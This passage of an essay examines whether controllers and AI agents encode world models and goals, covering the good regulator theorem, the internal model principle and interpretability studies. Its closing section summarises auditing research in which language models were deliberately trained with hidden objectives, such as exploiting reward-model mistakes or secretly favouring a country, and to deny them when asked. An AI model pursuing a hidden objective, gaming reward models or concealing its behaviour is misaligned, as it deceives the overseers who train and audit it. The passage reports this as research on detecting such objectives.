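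The best-known argument on the other side is in Roger Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. The proof doesn't establish the claim in the title. Virgo and colleagues note that it applies only to regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) go further in *General agents contain world models*, saying the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. A regulator that did the same thing in every state would meet this condition, but it doesn't seem to be a model of anything.

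Virgo and colleagues prove a more modest theorem, that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model. The observer treats each internal state of the regulator as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that could accompany it while the regulator is succeeding. These beliefs always change consistently, in that after each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every environmental state that is possible given the old belief, the action and the reading.

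The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state, so its "belief" that the door is in an acceptable position never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial. A detective's beliefs, by contrast, would change with every clue. The thermostat is much closer to the doorstop than to the detective, so the theorem is compatible with Kennaway's argument.

Control engineers have a more specific result, the internal model principle. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains, under suitable conditions a controller can cancel a class of disturbances perfectly only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. To cancel a constant push perfectly, the controller needs an internal part that can stay constant without any error to drive it. The simulated cruise control has this, because the output it has built up remains when the error disappears. To cancel a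 regular wave perfectly, a controller needs an internal part that can oscillate at the same frequency. The person with a gain of 30 needs neither, because their control isn't perfect.

### What a more general agent must encode

A thermostat has one simple task, but Richens and colleagues consider agents that can carry out many tasks, including some with several steps. They prove that anyone who can give such an agent enough different goals and observe what it does can work out how its environment behaves.

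Suppose a robot has a button that turns on a light 70% of the time. We ask it to choose between two goals for its next 100 presses: turning the light on at most 50 times, or more than 50 times. A competent robot will choose the second. If we raise the threshold from 50, it will switch to the first goal at about 70, so we can learn the probability from the robot's choices without pressing the button ourselves.

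Let P be the true probability of some result, n the greatest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The error in our estimate of P is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and the agent always does as well as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.1 for goals of 51 steps and 0.01 for goals of 5,001 steps. The theorem gives no useful limit on the error for agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove separately that the behaviour of even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

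They also tested the method on agents trained in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the world's rules with a small average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their world, act partly at random or handle fewer goals.

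Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also doesn't help much with finding an unknown goal, because the method for recovering the model requires the agent's goal. Inverse reinforcement learning requires a description of the agent's world, so an observer who knows neither the goal nor what the agent has learned about the world can't start with either method. The agents in the theorem also receive their goals from outside, as a cruise control receives its speed from the driver, so the result doesn't show where an agent's own goals are.

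### Opening artificial networks

Researchers can inspect and change every part of an artificial neural network, which nobody can do with a mouse. In the usual procedure, as Richens and colleagues describe it, the researcher learns to translate the network's internal activity into something meaningful, such as the positions of pieces on a game board. The researcher then changes that activity and checks whether the network behaves as if the board had changed. But the researcher usually decides in advance what to look for, so some of the knowledge may be in the translation and not in the network.

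Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) used this approach to study goals in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The network controlled a simulated mouse in a maze, and during training the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. The team found eleven parts of the network that tracked the cheese's position. By changing the activity in those parts, they could often steer the mouse towards a place they had chosen.

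This is stronger evidence than behaviour alone could give, because the team changed an internal state and left the maze as it was. But they had only partial control, partly because other parts of the network carried the same information. The eleven parts also seem to represent where the cheese is, not that the mouse should go to it. Altering them, like putting a candle next to a thermostat, changes a perception on which the goal depends. It doesn't show where the preference for cheese is, or whether any one part of the network contains it.

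Goals in language models are harder to find because they may not correspond to a place or a number. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked others to discover it. They first taught the model about mistakes made by reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited mistakes that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a list of habits.

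Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that found the objective had access to the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies. The successful teams' methods included using a second network to separate the model's internal activity into features people can interpret. But they also searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing answers, so their success doesn't show that anyone can read an objective directly from a network.

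*AuditBench* (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 56 language models, each given one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring a particular country. The models did not admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI investigator tried to discover each behaviour using different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only sent the models varied messages and examined their replies. Some tools that produced useful evidence on their own didn't help the investigator reach the right answer. The investigator also did worse when the models had been trained more thoroughly not to confess.

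In both studies, the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the objective or behaviour. Nobody knows the right answer in advance for goals that emerge in ordinary training. An auditor who found a feature for "complete the task at any cost" in Mythos 5 would still have to change it, predict which attacks would stop, and rerun the exercises.
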